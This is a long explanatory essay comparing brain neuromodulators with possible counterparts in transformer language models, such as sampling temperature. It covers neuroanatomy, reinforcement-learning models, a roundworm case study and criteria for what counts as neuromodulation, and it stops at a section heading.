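# Neuromodulation in brains and its possible counterparts in transformer language models

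## Brain neuromodulators and the parts of a transformer

Neuromodulators are chemical signals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs, or how synapses (the junctions between neurons) learn. They usually act over a wide area and for longer than an ordinary synaptic signal. Four of them, noradrenaline, serotonin, acetylcholine and dopamine, reach most of the brain from a few small groups of cells and play a part in sleep and waking, attention, mood, movement and learning. A transformer is the kind of artificial neural network behind large language models, which produce text by predicting one fragment of a word after another. Comparing the two requires an account of what neuromodulators do in a brain, which biologists have revised a good deal in recent years, and of what a transformer computes for each prediction.

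### Small nuclei, long axons

Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American texts) comes mostly from the locus coeruleus, a nucleus, or cluster of nerve-cell bodies, in the brainstem. The locus coeruleus has a total of 45,000 to 60,000 neurons in a healthy adult human, about 3,600 in a rat and about 1,500 in a mouse, according to *The locus coeruleus at the crossroads of inflammation and neurodegeneration* (Ahmad, Alemani and Feinstein, 2026). Serotonin comes from the nine raphe nuclei, also in the brainstem. The dorsal and median raphe, with one smaller neighbour, supply the forebrain in rodents, and according to *Functional Diversity of Serotonin Neurons in the Dorsal and Median Raphe Nuclei* the human arrangement is similar. The lower raphe nuclei send their fibres to the cerebellum and spinal cord, according to *Deciphering the Functions of Raphe–Hippocampal Serotonergic and Glutamatergic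 Circuits*.

The human brain has about 500,000 dopamine neurons, according to *In vitro modeling of the human dopaminergic system*, and most of them are in two parts of the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. They project most densely to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions, but they also reach the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the hippocampus. Unlike most dopamine neurons, the cells that supply the cortex with acetylcholine lie above the brainstem, in the basal forebrain. The striatum also has local acetylcholine neurons. In primates, almost all the acetylcholine in the cortex comes from one nucleus, the nucleus basalis of Meynert, according to *The Neuromodulatory Role of the Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Systems and Their Interplay*. *Vascular dementia and the cholinergic pathways* puts its size at about 200,000 neurons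 in each hemisphere. Leaving serotonin aside, these counts add up to roughly a million cells, in a brain of some 86 billion neurons.

So few cells can reach so far because each has an enormous axon, the fibre that carries its signals away. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* gives Bolam and Pissadaki's estimate that the axon of one human dopamine neuron in the substantia nigra is about 4.5 metres long and has 1 to 2.4 million synapses. The same type of neuron in a rat has about 102,000 to 245,000 synapses along its axon, according to *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*. *Complete morphologies of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons in the mouse* reports axon lengths of 11 to 49 centimetres for four acetylcholine neurons.

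Theorists idealise the locus coeruleus when they treat it, as they often do, as the source of a broadcast signal, meaning one low-dimensional signal that reaches many parts of a system at once. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 132 noradrenaline neurons from four mice. The axons averaged 34 centimetres, and the longest was 70 centimetres, which as far as the researchers knew was a record for a mouse neuron. Together the cells covered nearly the whole central nervous system, with only the striatum thinly supplied, but most single cells kept largely to one territory. Those in the upper part of the locus coeruleus went mainly to the forebrain, and those lower down to the hindbrain and spinal cord. This division affects behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues describe experiments in which the neurons that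 project to the spinal cord relieved pain, while those that project to the prefrontal cortex produced aversion and anxiety-like behaviour.

### Volume transmission

At a fast synapse, an electrical impulse in the sending neuron makes small packets of transmitter, called vesicles, fuse with the cell membrane. The transmitter crosses a cleft tens of nanometres wide and opens ion channels in the receiving neuron. The process takes about a millisecond, and the signal stays between the two cells (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024, *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*).

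Neuromodulators mostly travel by volume transmission instead. The axon releases them from swellings called varicosities, which usually face no partner cell. The molecules then diffuse through the fluid between cells until they reach a receptor. For serotonin in the parietal cortex, the average distance from a varicosity to a receptor is about 8 micrometres, hundreds of times the width of a synaptic cleft. For dopamine, Özçete and colleagues cite recent work in which only about 1% of varicosities had a synapse-like contact, so the millions of "synapses" per neuron in the older estimates are better read as possible release points. Most neuromodulator receptors are G protein-coupled. They don't open a channel themselves but start a chain of reactions inside the cell that can alter its excitability for some time. In *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, Zhang,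 Monteggia and Kavalali (2025) give a timescale of under a few milliseconds for fast synchronous release and seconds to minutes, sometimes hours, for neuromodulation.

Neuromodulation tends to be slow and diffuse, but there are clear exceptions. In the striatum, acetylcholine can make dopamine axons fire within a few milliseconds, although the axons that release acetylcholine touch dopamine axons no more often than chance would predict. One serotonin receptor, 5-HT3, is itself an ion channel and responds just as fast. Even dopamine acting through a G protein-coupled receptor can produce a current within tens of milliseconds. Özçete and colleagues estimate that the concentration of released dopamine also falls quickly, from hundreds of millimolar at the mouth of a vesicle to the nanomolar range within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres. A neuromodulator's effect therefore lasts long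 in large part because of the chemistry inside the receiving cell.

Neuromodulatory neurons have a slow baseline rate of firing, called tonic activity, of 0.2 to 10 impulses a second in dopamine neurons and 0.03 to 3 in serotonin neurons. They also fire in brief bursts, called phasic activity. In the same review, Özçete and colleagues question a familiar model that links tonic firing to a steady background level of the chemical. They think the steady level reported for dopamine, about 2 nanomolar, is probably an artefact of instruments that average over too much space and time. In their model, baseline firing produces isolated sparks of dopamine that reach only nearby receptors, while a burst across many neurons makes the sparks overlap and reach receptors further away. They doubt that this works for noradrenaline and serotonin, whose axons are sparser.

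Researchers still disagree about how acetylcholine travels in the cortex. Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, counted varicosities in the sensory cortex of two-week-old rats, built the counts into a detailed simulation and ran it with synaptic release and with volume release. Synaptic release, or weak volume release, matched the timing in experiments better than stronger volume release did. Newcastle University's press release, *How the brain's chemical messengers control consciousness and sleep* (2026), presented this as resolving a long-standing debate. Colangelo and colleagues were more careful, and expect that only large three-dimensional electron microscope reconstructions will settle the matter. Published estimates of the share of acetylcholine varicosities that form synapses in rodent cortex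 range from 14% to 66%. Their simulation also represents a neuromodulator as an extra conductance added to each cell, without changing the cell's own channels, so it omits much of what distinguishes modulation from ordinary input.

### One chemical, many receptors

A neuromodulator's effect on a cell depends on the cell's receptors. Serotonin has 14 receptor subtypes and noradrenaline nine, and they set off different reactions. Noradrenaline binds more readily to its α2 receptors than to the α1 and β families, according to *Progressive noradrenergic degeneration and motor cortical dysfunction in Parkinson's disease*, so low and high concentrations may act through different receptors. Many of the α2 receptors sit on the axons that release noradrenaline, where they regulate further release. *The Role of α-Synuclein in the Regulation of Serotonin System* notes that certain neurons deep in the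 prefrontal cortex carry both 5-HT1A and 5-HT2A serotonin receptors, which have opposite effects on the neurons' firing.

These varied effects may fall into two kinds. In *A unified model library maps how neuromodulation reshapes the excitability landscape*, Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe (2025) fitted a simple model neuron with nine adjustable parameters to each of 30 recordings. The recordings covered seven types of neuron from humans and rodents, some in normal conditions and others under one of five neuromodulators. Every effect either scaled a neuron's existing pattern of firing, making it stronger or weaker, or switched the neuron to a different pattern. Scaling is close to what engineers call a change of gain, the factor by which a unit multiplies its input before responding. Switching has no such simple counterpart, because the model's equations then behave in a qualitatively different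 way. The data are thin for such a general rule, because Guarino and colleagues had to read the voltage traces off figures in published papers, often with only one or a few traces for each condition.

### Doya's four parameters

None of this explains what the chemicals are for. The computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya looked for an answer in reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from reward. An agent of this kind estimates the value V of each state s in which it may find itself, which is the reward r that it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

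V(s) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the time scale. A rule of thumb in OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, is that the agent takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps into account, so 0.9 gives ten steps and 0.99 a hundred. After each action the agent compares the outcome with its expectation. The difference is the reward prediction error δ, where s′ is the state in which it has ended up:

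δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

It then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate is roughly an average over the last ten experiences. Finally it has to choose. A standard rule makes the probability of each action a grow with its value:

p(aᵢ) = exp(β V(aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β V(aⱼ))

The parameter β is called the inverse temperature, after a similar formula in physics. If two actions have values 1 and 2, the agent picks the better one half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

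Engineers usually tune such parameters by trial and error, whereas even simple animals adjust to new surroundings without help. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, proposed that neuromodulators adjust these parameters, with one chemical for each.

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | The estimated value of what came before goes up |
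| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choice becomes less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New experience replaces old estimates faster |

Doya wrote only that noradrenaline controls β, which leaves open whether more noradrenaline makes choices more or less random. Adaptive gain theory, a later account by Aston-Jones and Cohen, links high tonic activity in the locus coeruleus to exploration.

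The dopamine row has the best support, since recordings from midbrain neurons have shown the prediction error directly. The evidence for the serotonin row is respectable. Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe fire more while rats wait for food or water, and several laboratories have made animals more patient by stimulating those neurons with light. But OIST also lists findings that fit badly, including a role for the same neurons in switching choices and a model in which they adjust the learning rate, which the table assigns to acetylcholine. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008) already showed some overlap, listing dopamine and noradrenaline beside serotonin in its table of experiments on delayed reward.

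The newest difficulty concerns noradrenaline. Su and colleagues trained mice to lick a left or right tube for water, and recorded from locus coeruleus neurons as the mice adapted to occasional changes in the odds. Noradrenaline fibres in the frontal cortex were more active when a mouse switched sides than when it stayed, which fits a role in exploration. But after the outcome, activity in the same fibres followed the reward prediction error, which the table assigns to dopamine. Su and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline may carry this signal to the cortex while dopamine carries it to the striatum and nearby regions. If they are right, the one-to-one pairing of chemicals with parameters fails in at least one case. The mapping is still useful as a list of settings that any learning agent needs and that something in the brain must regulate.

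### Yu and Dayan's two uncertainties

In *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty*, Yu and Dayan asked what acetylcholine and noradrenaline each do in perception. Applying either one directly to the cortex has similar and confusingly varied effects, so they used behavioural evidence to tell the two apart. They proposed that acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty, the known unreliability of one's own model of the world, and that noradrenaline tracks unexpected uncertainty, which arises when observations clash with a model that should have worked. If a weather forecast is usually wrong one day in five, an unpredicted wet afternoon is little reason to revise that estimate. If a forecast that has been right all year fails six days in a row, something has changed, and its past record is no longer a good guide.

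Their model is a version of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy observations. The quantity drifts slowly and, on rare occasions, jumps. The observer keeps an estimate m and a variance s² that expresses how unsure the estimate is. Reduced to a single number, the update for a new observation x with noise variance n² is:

m ← m + K (x − m), with K = s² / (s² + n²)

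Acetylcholine stands for s². The larger it is, the more the new observation counts and the faster the observer learns. Noradrenaline signals that the error x − m is too large for the known uncertainty to explain. The observer then assumes that a jump has happened and adds a large amount to s² before updating. With s² = 1 and n² = 9, for example, K is 0.1, so the estimate moves only 10% of the way to the new observation. If the noradrenaline signal adds 80 to s², K rises to 0.9 and the estimate moves 90% of the way. High acetylcholine also makes errors less surprising, which keeps noradrenaline low, while a noradrenaline signal raises the uncertainty and therefore acetylcholine.

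Several findings fit this split between acetylcholine and noradrenaline. Locus coeruleus neurons fire in response to novel objects and when a learned association reverses, and their firing subsides once the change is familiar. When the rules of a task change, levels of both chemicals rise, but noradrenaline drops back quickly while acetylcholine stays elevated for longer. The split also fixed a problem in Yu and Dayan's earlier theory, in which more acetylcholine slowed learning about the current context, contrary to their intuition.

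In both accounts, acetylcholine speeds up learning. They differ on noradrenaline, which adjusts the randomness of choice in Doya's scheme and the response to a changed environment in Yu and Dayan's. The mouse recordings do not show which account is right. A signal for unexpected events should rise after both a surprising reward and a surprising disappointment, but the activity in the frontal cortex rose with one and fell with the other. Some other locus coeruleus neurons did respond to missing rewards, so such a signal may exist elsewhere in the nucleus. Both accounts are still hypotheses, and Yu and Dayan said they did not consider unexpected uncertainty to be noradrenaline's only role.

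### One token through a transformer

Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer design in 2017. When a model has to continue the text "The locus coeruleus releases", a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. For the last token, "releases", the model looks up this number in a table to get an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

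A layer has two parts, and attention is the one that moves information between positions. At each position an attention head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at "releases" meets the keys of its own and all earlier positions, and each match gives a weight:

weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If the key at "coeruleus" closely matches the query at "releases", the head adds information about that nucleus to the stream at "releases". A layer has many heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

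The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to a greater width, passes it through a non-linear function and shrinks it again. Much of what the model has learned about noradrenaline may come in at this step. In a typical current design the whole layer amounts to two additions, where "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size:

x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + feed-forward(norm(x))

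After dozens of such layers, a last matrix turns the vector at "releases" into logits, one raw score z for each token in the vocabulary. The program divides the logits by the sampling temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This is the same choice rule as in reinforcement learning, with logits in place of values and 1/T in place of β. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, perhaps the first piece of "noradrenaline". It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

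### What lasts from one token to the next

The weights, which are the billions of numbers in all these matrices, are set by training and stay frozen in normal use, so a conversation does not change the network for the next user. Two things carry over from one token to the next: the text so far and the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer. Each position reads only itself and earlier positions, so later text never changes an earlier token's keys and values, and the program can compute them once and reuse them. A program that lost its cache could rebuild it by running the text through the network again. Once the next token has been produced, the residual stream at a position has no further use, apart from the keys and values computed from it. Any change that lasts longer than one token must therefore be in the text, the cache or a setting outside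 the network, such as T.

A language model with frozen weights can still pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. OIST compares this with a 2018 experiment by Wang and colleagues on a recurrent network, an older design that carries a hidden state from step to step. They trained the network on many versions of a task in which two options gave rewards with different probabilities. Afterwards, with its weights fixed, the network still adapted to new probabilities because its hidden state kept track of recent choices and rewards. At that stage, such a network has no separate setting for Doya's α. How fast new rewards change its choices depends on how the trained weights update its activity.

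## What counts as a neuromodulatory mechanism

Biologists have no agreed test for what counts as a counterpart to acetylcholine, so whether the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained has one depends on the criteria used. These six criteria are a working set assembled from the literature, and no single source lists them all.

1. Breadth: one low-dimensional signal reaches many targets.
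2. Modulation: the signal changes how its targets process their inputs, or learn from them, and does not carry the content of those inputs.
3. Target-specific response: different targets respond to the same signal in different ways.
4. Persistence: the effect outlasts the processing step that it alters.
5. Self-control: the system itself sets the level of the signal.
6. A tie to needs or values: the level depends on what is good or bad for the system, or for the goal that it pursues.

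*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest match to this list, a set of questions about any diffuse signal in an animal: how far it spreads, how long it acts, which cells and receptors respond, and whether it changes later behaviour or the regulation of the body.

### Reasons for the six criteria

Neuromodulatory signals are broad because small nuclei project to most of the brain. A signal of one or a few numbers that reaches thousands of cells can put them into a common state but can't control each cell separately. The criterion requires a low-dimensional signal because a transformer's residual stream also reaches every layer, but carries thousands of numbers at each position.

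The modulation criterion relies on a distinction between activity state and dynamic state. *Brainstem Modulation of Large-Scale Intrinsic Cortical Activity Correlations* (van den Brink, Pfeffer and Donner, 2019) takes this distinction from earlier models of the cortex. The activity state consists of quantities that change within milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, such as a neuron's voltage and impulses. The dynamic state consists of parameters that change over seconds to tens of seconds and multiply the fast quantities. In a unit that responds with f(g·x), the input x belongs to the activity state and the gain g to the dynamic state. If g goes from 1 to 2, the unit responds to an input of 3 as it previously did to an input of 6. If there is no input, the change in g has no effect. Van den Brink and colleagues call the division "likely oversimplified" because acetylcholine and serotonin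 also open ion channels in some cells and so drive the activity state directly.

The criterion includes learning because neuromodulators also gate changes in synapses. *Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment* cites decades of experimental work supporting this role.

If every target responded to a broadcast signal in the same way, the signal would do little more than turn overall activity up or down. Receptors for each neuromodulator are unevenly distributed across the human cortex, so the output of one nucleus can have a different effect in each region. Neuromodulation also persists beyond a single computation, unlike the many multiplications that happen within one. In a transformer, the natural processing step is the production of one token, so an attention weight that the network recomputes for every token does not persist in this sense.

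A setting does not count as self-control if somebody else chooses its value. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build an artificial agent with something like a neuromodulator. The designer decides what the chemical does in an animal and what it signals, finds a corresponding quantity that the agent can measure, and writes a function from that quantity to one of the agent's settings. In their example, the agent's inverse temperature β is 1 divided by its average uncertainty about the available actions, which it estimates from the disagreement among several copies of itself. The agent therefore explores more when it is unsure, without anyone adjusting β.

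The last criterion excludes the many automatic controllers that have nothing to do with what matters to an organism. Orexin neurons in the hypothalamus, which help keep an animal awake, meet it because they respond to glucose, to the hunger-related hormones leptin and ghrelin, and to acid and carbon dioxide (Guillaumin and Burdakov, 2021, *Neuropeptides as Primary Mediators of Brain Circuit Connectivity*). A stricter version would require a body with variables to keep in balance, as in hunger and thirst, which would exclude every language model by definition. The wording "needs or values" also admits a system that has only goals or rewards, such as Doya's reinforcement learner.

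### Dwelling and roaming in a roundworm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, which researchers can identify individually by name. On a lawn of the bacteria it eats, the worm alternates between two states, dwelling and roaming. A dwelling worm moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area, while a roaming worm crosses the lawn quickly and seldom turns. In *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013) filmed worms for 90 minutes at a time and found that spells of dwelling lasted about eight minutes on average. Most spells of roaming lasted little more than a minute, but about 15% belonged to a longer type that averaged nearly nine minutes.

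To find what keeps a worm roaming or dwelling, they screened 57 mutant strains, most of which lacked one receptor, and measured how much of a lawn each worm explored in 16 hours. Worms that lacked the serotonin receptor MOD-1 or could not make serotonin explored more than normal, with shorter spells of dwelling and longer spells of roaming. Worms without PDF (pigment dispersing factor, a small protein-like signal) or its receptor showed the opposite pattern.

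Flavell and colleagues then used light to activate the serotonin neurons for one minute. This made 70% of roaming worms start dwelling, compared with 19% of controls, and the worms kept dwelling after the neurons were switched off, for about as long as they naturally would. To imitate PDF, the researchers used light to raise the level of a messenger molecule inside the cells that carry the PDF receptor. One minute of this made 77% of dwelling worms roam, compared with 11% of controls. Worms with neither MOD-1 nor the PDF receptor still switched between the two states but stayed in each only briefly. Serotonin and PDF therefore prolong states that another circuit, which the study did not identify, can produce briefly on its own.

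The case easily meets most of the criteria. For breadth, Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues (2023) report in *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System* that the worm has only three pairs of serotonin neurons. One pair, NSM, releases serotonin beside the nerve ring, a bundle with fibres from 196 neurons. The routes that Flavell and colleagues inferred for serotonin and PDF do not match the synapses in the worm's wiring diagram.

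Evidence for target-specific response comes from Dag and colleagues, who bred 64 strains with every possible combination of the worm's six known serotonin receptors. Three receptors could each slow the worm without the others, and the remaining three only adjusted the effect. When the researchers moved receptors into different cells, whether the slowing was brief or lasting depended on the type of cell, not the receptor. The source of the serotonin may matter too. *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions* reports that serotonin from another pair of neurons, ADF, promotes roaming through the receptor SER-5, while serotonin from NSM promotes dwelling. Flavell and colleagues had seen no change in exploration when they removed serotonin from ADF or deleted SER-5, so this is unsettled. If the newer account is right, the worm has at least two serotonin signals, and measuring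 its overall serotonin level would not tell them apart.

The light experiments show persistence directly, and feedback causes part of it. The NSM neurons stay active in long bouts while a worm dwells, and *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states* found that these bouts are less persistent in worms without serotonin. Serotonin therefore helps keep the neurons that release it active. Away from food, however, Dag and colleagues found that slowing lasted roughly as long as the stimulation of NSM. The long-lasting slowing on a bacterial lawn probably depends on the whole circuit and the worm's surroundings as well as on serotonin.

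The worm also produces this signal on its own and adjusts it according to food. Flavell and colleagues recorded peaks of NSM activity, about a minute long, with no visible outside trigger. NSM has a sensory ending in the throat that detects large sugar molecules from swallowed bacteria (*Identification of bacterial signals that modulate enteric sensory neurons to influence behavior*), and its activity rises with the density of the food. Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009) found in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior* that the time worms spend dwelling depends on the nutritional value of the food and on what they have eaten before. In worms that had fasted for three hours, the same stimulation of NSM caused longer slowing. Fasting strengthened the effect of the receptor MOD-1 but not that of another receptor, SER-4, so hunger changes how the targets respond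 to serotonin as well as how much they receive.

Only the modulation criterion is hard to apply to the worm. PDF works through a G protein-coupled receptor, as most neuromodulators do. But MOD-1 is a chloride channel that serotonin opens, so serotonin inhibits its target cells directly, as an ordinary fast transmitter would. In a single cell, this looks like an input rather than a change in how the cell responds to inputs. Across the circuit, it looks like modulation, because neither chemical specifies a movement. Forward runs, reversals and turns occur in both states, in different combinations. In an article from MIT's Picower Institute, Steven Flavell compares the physical connections between neurons to a road map and the effect of neuromodulators to changes in the traffic. The worm meets the criterion only if we apply it to circuits as well as cells.

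### Glutamate, caffeine and a fixed constant

Three harder cases show what the criteria exclude, and why they need all six.

| Criterion | Glutamate at one fast synapse | Caffeine | A fixed global constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | No | Yes | Wide reach, but no signal |
| Modulation | No | Yes | No |
| Target-specific response | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| Persistence | No | Yes, for hours | Permanent |
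| Self-control | Yes | Depends on the boundary of the system | No |
| Tie to needs or values | Not in general | Depends on the boundary of the system | No |

Glutamate is the brain's main fast excitatory transmitter, but Guillaumin and Burdakov point out that it also has slow, G protein-coupled receptors with long-lasting effects. The same molecule can therefore meet the criteria in one place but not in another, so the criteria must be applied to a signal together with its receptors and targets, not to a molecule alone.

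Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up in the brain during waking and makes people sleepy. Caffeine reaches the whole brain, changes how many circuits respond and lasts for hours. It fails the self-control criterion if the system is the brain, because the brain does not make it. But if the system is the whole person, who drinks coffee when tired, the system does regulate the dose according to need. The same question of where to draw the system's boundary arises for any setting that a user or company adjusts from outside a language model.

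A multiplier counts as a signal only if something can change it while the system runs. A constant does not modulate anything, even if it applies everywhere. For example, the attention formula divides every match between query and key by √d. In the basic design, an engineer could remove this division, divide the query matrices by √d instead, and get exactly the same outputs, so the constant is just part of the weights.

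### The lack of a sharp definition

One objection to comparing neuromodulation with mechanisms in transformers is that biologists do not define "neuromodulator" sharply, so the comparison has no fixed target. Guillaumin and Burdakov write that the term "modulatory" is "not clearly defined", and they think it misdescribes some of the chemicals that usually carry the label. Their best example is the connection from orexin neurons to a group of neurons that release histamine and promote wakefulness. Orexin neurons release glutamate as well as orexin. When researchers stimulated them steadily with light, glutamate caused an initial burst of activity in the histamine neurons, which faded after a couple of seconds. Orexin caused a slower, lasting response that accounted for most of the impulses. Drugs that blocked one response left the other intact. In this circuit, then, orexin excites the histamine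 neurons directly rather than modifying the effect of glutamate. Melanin-concentrating hormone, which a neighbouring group of cells releases, fits the textbook idea of modulation much better, because it seems to have no direct effect on its targets' voltage and acts by altering their glutamate and GABA signals.

The objection means that not every mechanism will get a clear yes or no, but comparing mechanisms on the six criteria can still be useful. Orexin scores well on breadth, persistence and a tie to needs, but badly on modulation in the circuit just described. Knowing this is more useful than knowing whether orexin counts as a neuromodulator. A vague definition also lets someone who wants a language model to have neuromodulators, or not to have them, adjust the definition afterwards to get that answer. Fixing the criteria on animals first makes this harder.

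### One scalar, several behaviours

A recurrent network shows how much a single number can do. Tsuda, Pate and colleagues, in *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, simulated 200 units, 80% of them excitatory and 20% inhibitory. Each unit has an internal current x and a firing rate r = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With a modulating factor f applied to the whole network, the currents follow

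τ dx/dt = −x + f W r + W_in u + noise

where W holds the connection strengths between units, u is the stimulus, W_in holds the input weights and τ sets how fast each unit reacts. The stimulus was either a pulse or nothing. With f = 1, the researchers trained the network to answer a pulse with +1 and no pulse with 0. With f = 0.5, the correct answers to the same stimuli were 0 and −1. Ten separately trained networks all learned both behaviours with one set of weights.

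A uniform change in the weights can alter this network's behaviour because each unit responds non-linearly and feeds back into the others at each of 200 time steps. The change shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition and sends the activity along a different path. In a network with a single linear layer, halving the weights would only halve the output. The method worked when the factor applied to any share of the units from 10% to 100%, and when it applied only to excitatory or only to inhibitory units. Two stimuli with three possible answers to each give nine possible behaviours, and single networks learned all nine. In one version, each behaviour had its own tenth of the units, with a factor of 2.5. In another, the factor took nine different values. The version with separate groups is weaker evidence of breadth, because nine signals to nine groups of units are closer to a set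 of switches than to one broadcast.

Tsuda and colleagues trained 29 networks at factors of 1 and 9, then tested them at values in between. The output moved smoothly from one behaviour to the other, but the factor that produced half the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 across networks, even though all had learned the same task. They suggest that such differences may help explain why patients respond so differently to psychiatric drugs.

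They also compared their networks with fruit flies. Hungry flies extend their mouthparts towards weaker sugar solutions than fed flies do, and so do flies that have eaten L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine. The researchers trained networks to match the responses of fed flies at f = 1 and of flies starved for two days at f = 5. At f = 3, which was not used in training, the networks' responses resembled those of flies starved for one day and of flies on a medium dose of L-dopa.

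An ordinary input can also switch a network between behaviours. Tsuda and colleagues trained comparison networks with an extra input indicating the desired behaviour. They acknowledge that these networks can solve the same tasks, but found the scaled networks more robust to noise. In a later abstract, they describe neuromodulation as a single scalar that reaches many neurons, in contrast to a specific contextual input.

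Of the six criteria, the factor f does well on breadth and modulation. It has no receptors, although a uniform factor can still affect units differently because their connections differ, and the researchers chose which units it reached. It lasts for a whole trial because they held it constant. It fails on self-control and on needs, since nothing in the network computes f or measures hunger. The study demonstrates that a scalar can select among behaviours stored in shared weights, but not how a network would come to produce that scalar, which is the harder problem. The work on volume transmission mentioned above partly addresses this with a recurrent network that generates its own modulating signals.

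### Function, mechanism and metaphor

A claim that part of a machine resembles a neuromodulator can have at least two testable meanings. The two may share a function, which means they play the same role, such as making choices more or less random. They may also share a mechanism, which means they play that role in the same way, such as through a broadcast signal that changes gain according to the receptors on each target. The claim can also be a loose metaphor that makes no prediction. For example, no experiment on a cheerful chatbot could disprove the statement that it is "high on serotonin".

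The fly comparison is good evidence for a shared function, because it predicted the response to a dose outside the training data. It is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because, although the curves match, many mechanisms could produce a smooth transition between two end points. The study also did not test whether synapses in a fly scale uniformly. Showing a shared mechanism would require intervening inside the system, as Flavell and colleagues did when they deleted a receptor and then restored it in chosen cells.

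Engineers have built artificial networks that use diffusing signals to form task-specific modules and to forget less of what they learned earlier. Sinmez and colleagues accept that these signals are comparable in function to biological ones, but they deny that this establishes a similar biological organisation, let alone similar experience.

### Strict and loose definitions

Li, Xu and Kane (2025) give the strictest account of what an artificial neuromodulator should be in *Neuro-Vesicles*. They say it should be a separate dynamical system, with its own state and laws of change, that acts on the main network only through local events. They object to applying the term neuromodulation to a mechanism that is only one more term in the network's ordinary arithmetic, and call such a mechanism a "tensor decoration" (a tensor is an array of numbers). Their examples are gates that scale activations,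 FiLM layers (which scale and shift activations according to context), hypernetworks (networks that generate the weights of other networks) and attention. They argue that all of these work in the same space and at the same speed as the rest of the network.

Li and colleagues propose adding a population of mobile objects, called vesicles, to an existing network. Each vesicle has a vector of contents, a type, a location, a remaining lifetime and an optional internal state. Parts of the network emit vesicles at rates that depend on local activity and error. A vesicle moves between connected parts, and at each stop it may dock, with a probability that depends on its contents and the activity there. If it docks, it can change activations, weights, the learning rule or an external memory. It disappears when its lifetime runs out. Li and colleagues describe how to build a small prototype, but they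 call the paper "theory-heavy and experiment-light", and it offers no evidence that adding vesicles improves a network.

The worm only partly fits this strict view. Serotonin has its own chemistry and timing, but the cells that release neuromodulators are not a separate system. For example, the neuron AVB releases PDF and also drives forward movement through ordinary fast synapses. Li and colleagues' proposal is less like volume transmission than its name suggests, because its vesicles travel only along the network's connections, whereas serotonin and PDF take routes that differ from the worm's wiring.

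The mathematics also makes the boundary softer than the title implies. To train such a system, Li and colleagues replace the individual vesicles with a density ρ of vesicles at each place. If movement between places is left out, the density changes by

ρ(t+1) = ρ(t) + emission(t) − δ ρ(t)

where δ is the rate of decay. With δ = 0.1 and no new emission, 35% of the density is left after ten steps, so past events go on affecting the network. With δ = 1, nothing carries over, and the density at each step depends only on what the network has just emitted. That is an ordinary gate, computed afresh each time. Li and colleagues say themselves that many short-lived vesicles reproduce FiLM layers, hypernetworks or attention. The difference between their system and a "decoration" is therefore largely one of persistence, and a plain array of numbers can have that too.

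At the other extreme, counting any learned signal that changes gain as neuromodulation would be simple but far too broad. It would capture a large part of what noradrenaline does in the cortex, which is to multiply responses. But transformers also multiply one computed quantity by another in almost every layer, through attention and often through learned gates. The label would therefore fit nearly every operation in a transformer and could not identify anything the transformer might lack.

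The six criteria fall between these positions. They require that the effect last, that the system control it, and that it depend on something the system needs or values, but they don't require mobile particles or a separate module. Gain alone satisfies only one of the six.

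## Sampling temperature and noradrenaline

In Doya's scheme, noradrenaline controls the inverse temperature, β. The program that runs a language model uses a formula of the same form, dividing the model's logits by a temperature, T, so sampling temperature is the most obvious candidate for a counterpart to noradrenaline. Researchers have studied the effects of both by giving people drugs that act on noradrenaline and by running language models at different temperatures, often in similar choice games.

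### Three logits at three temperatures

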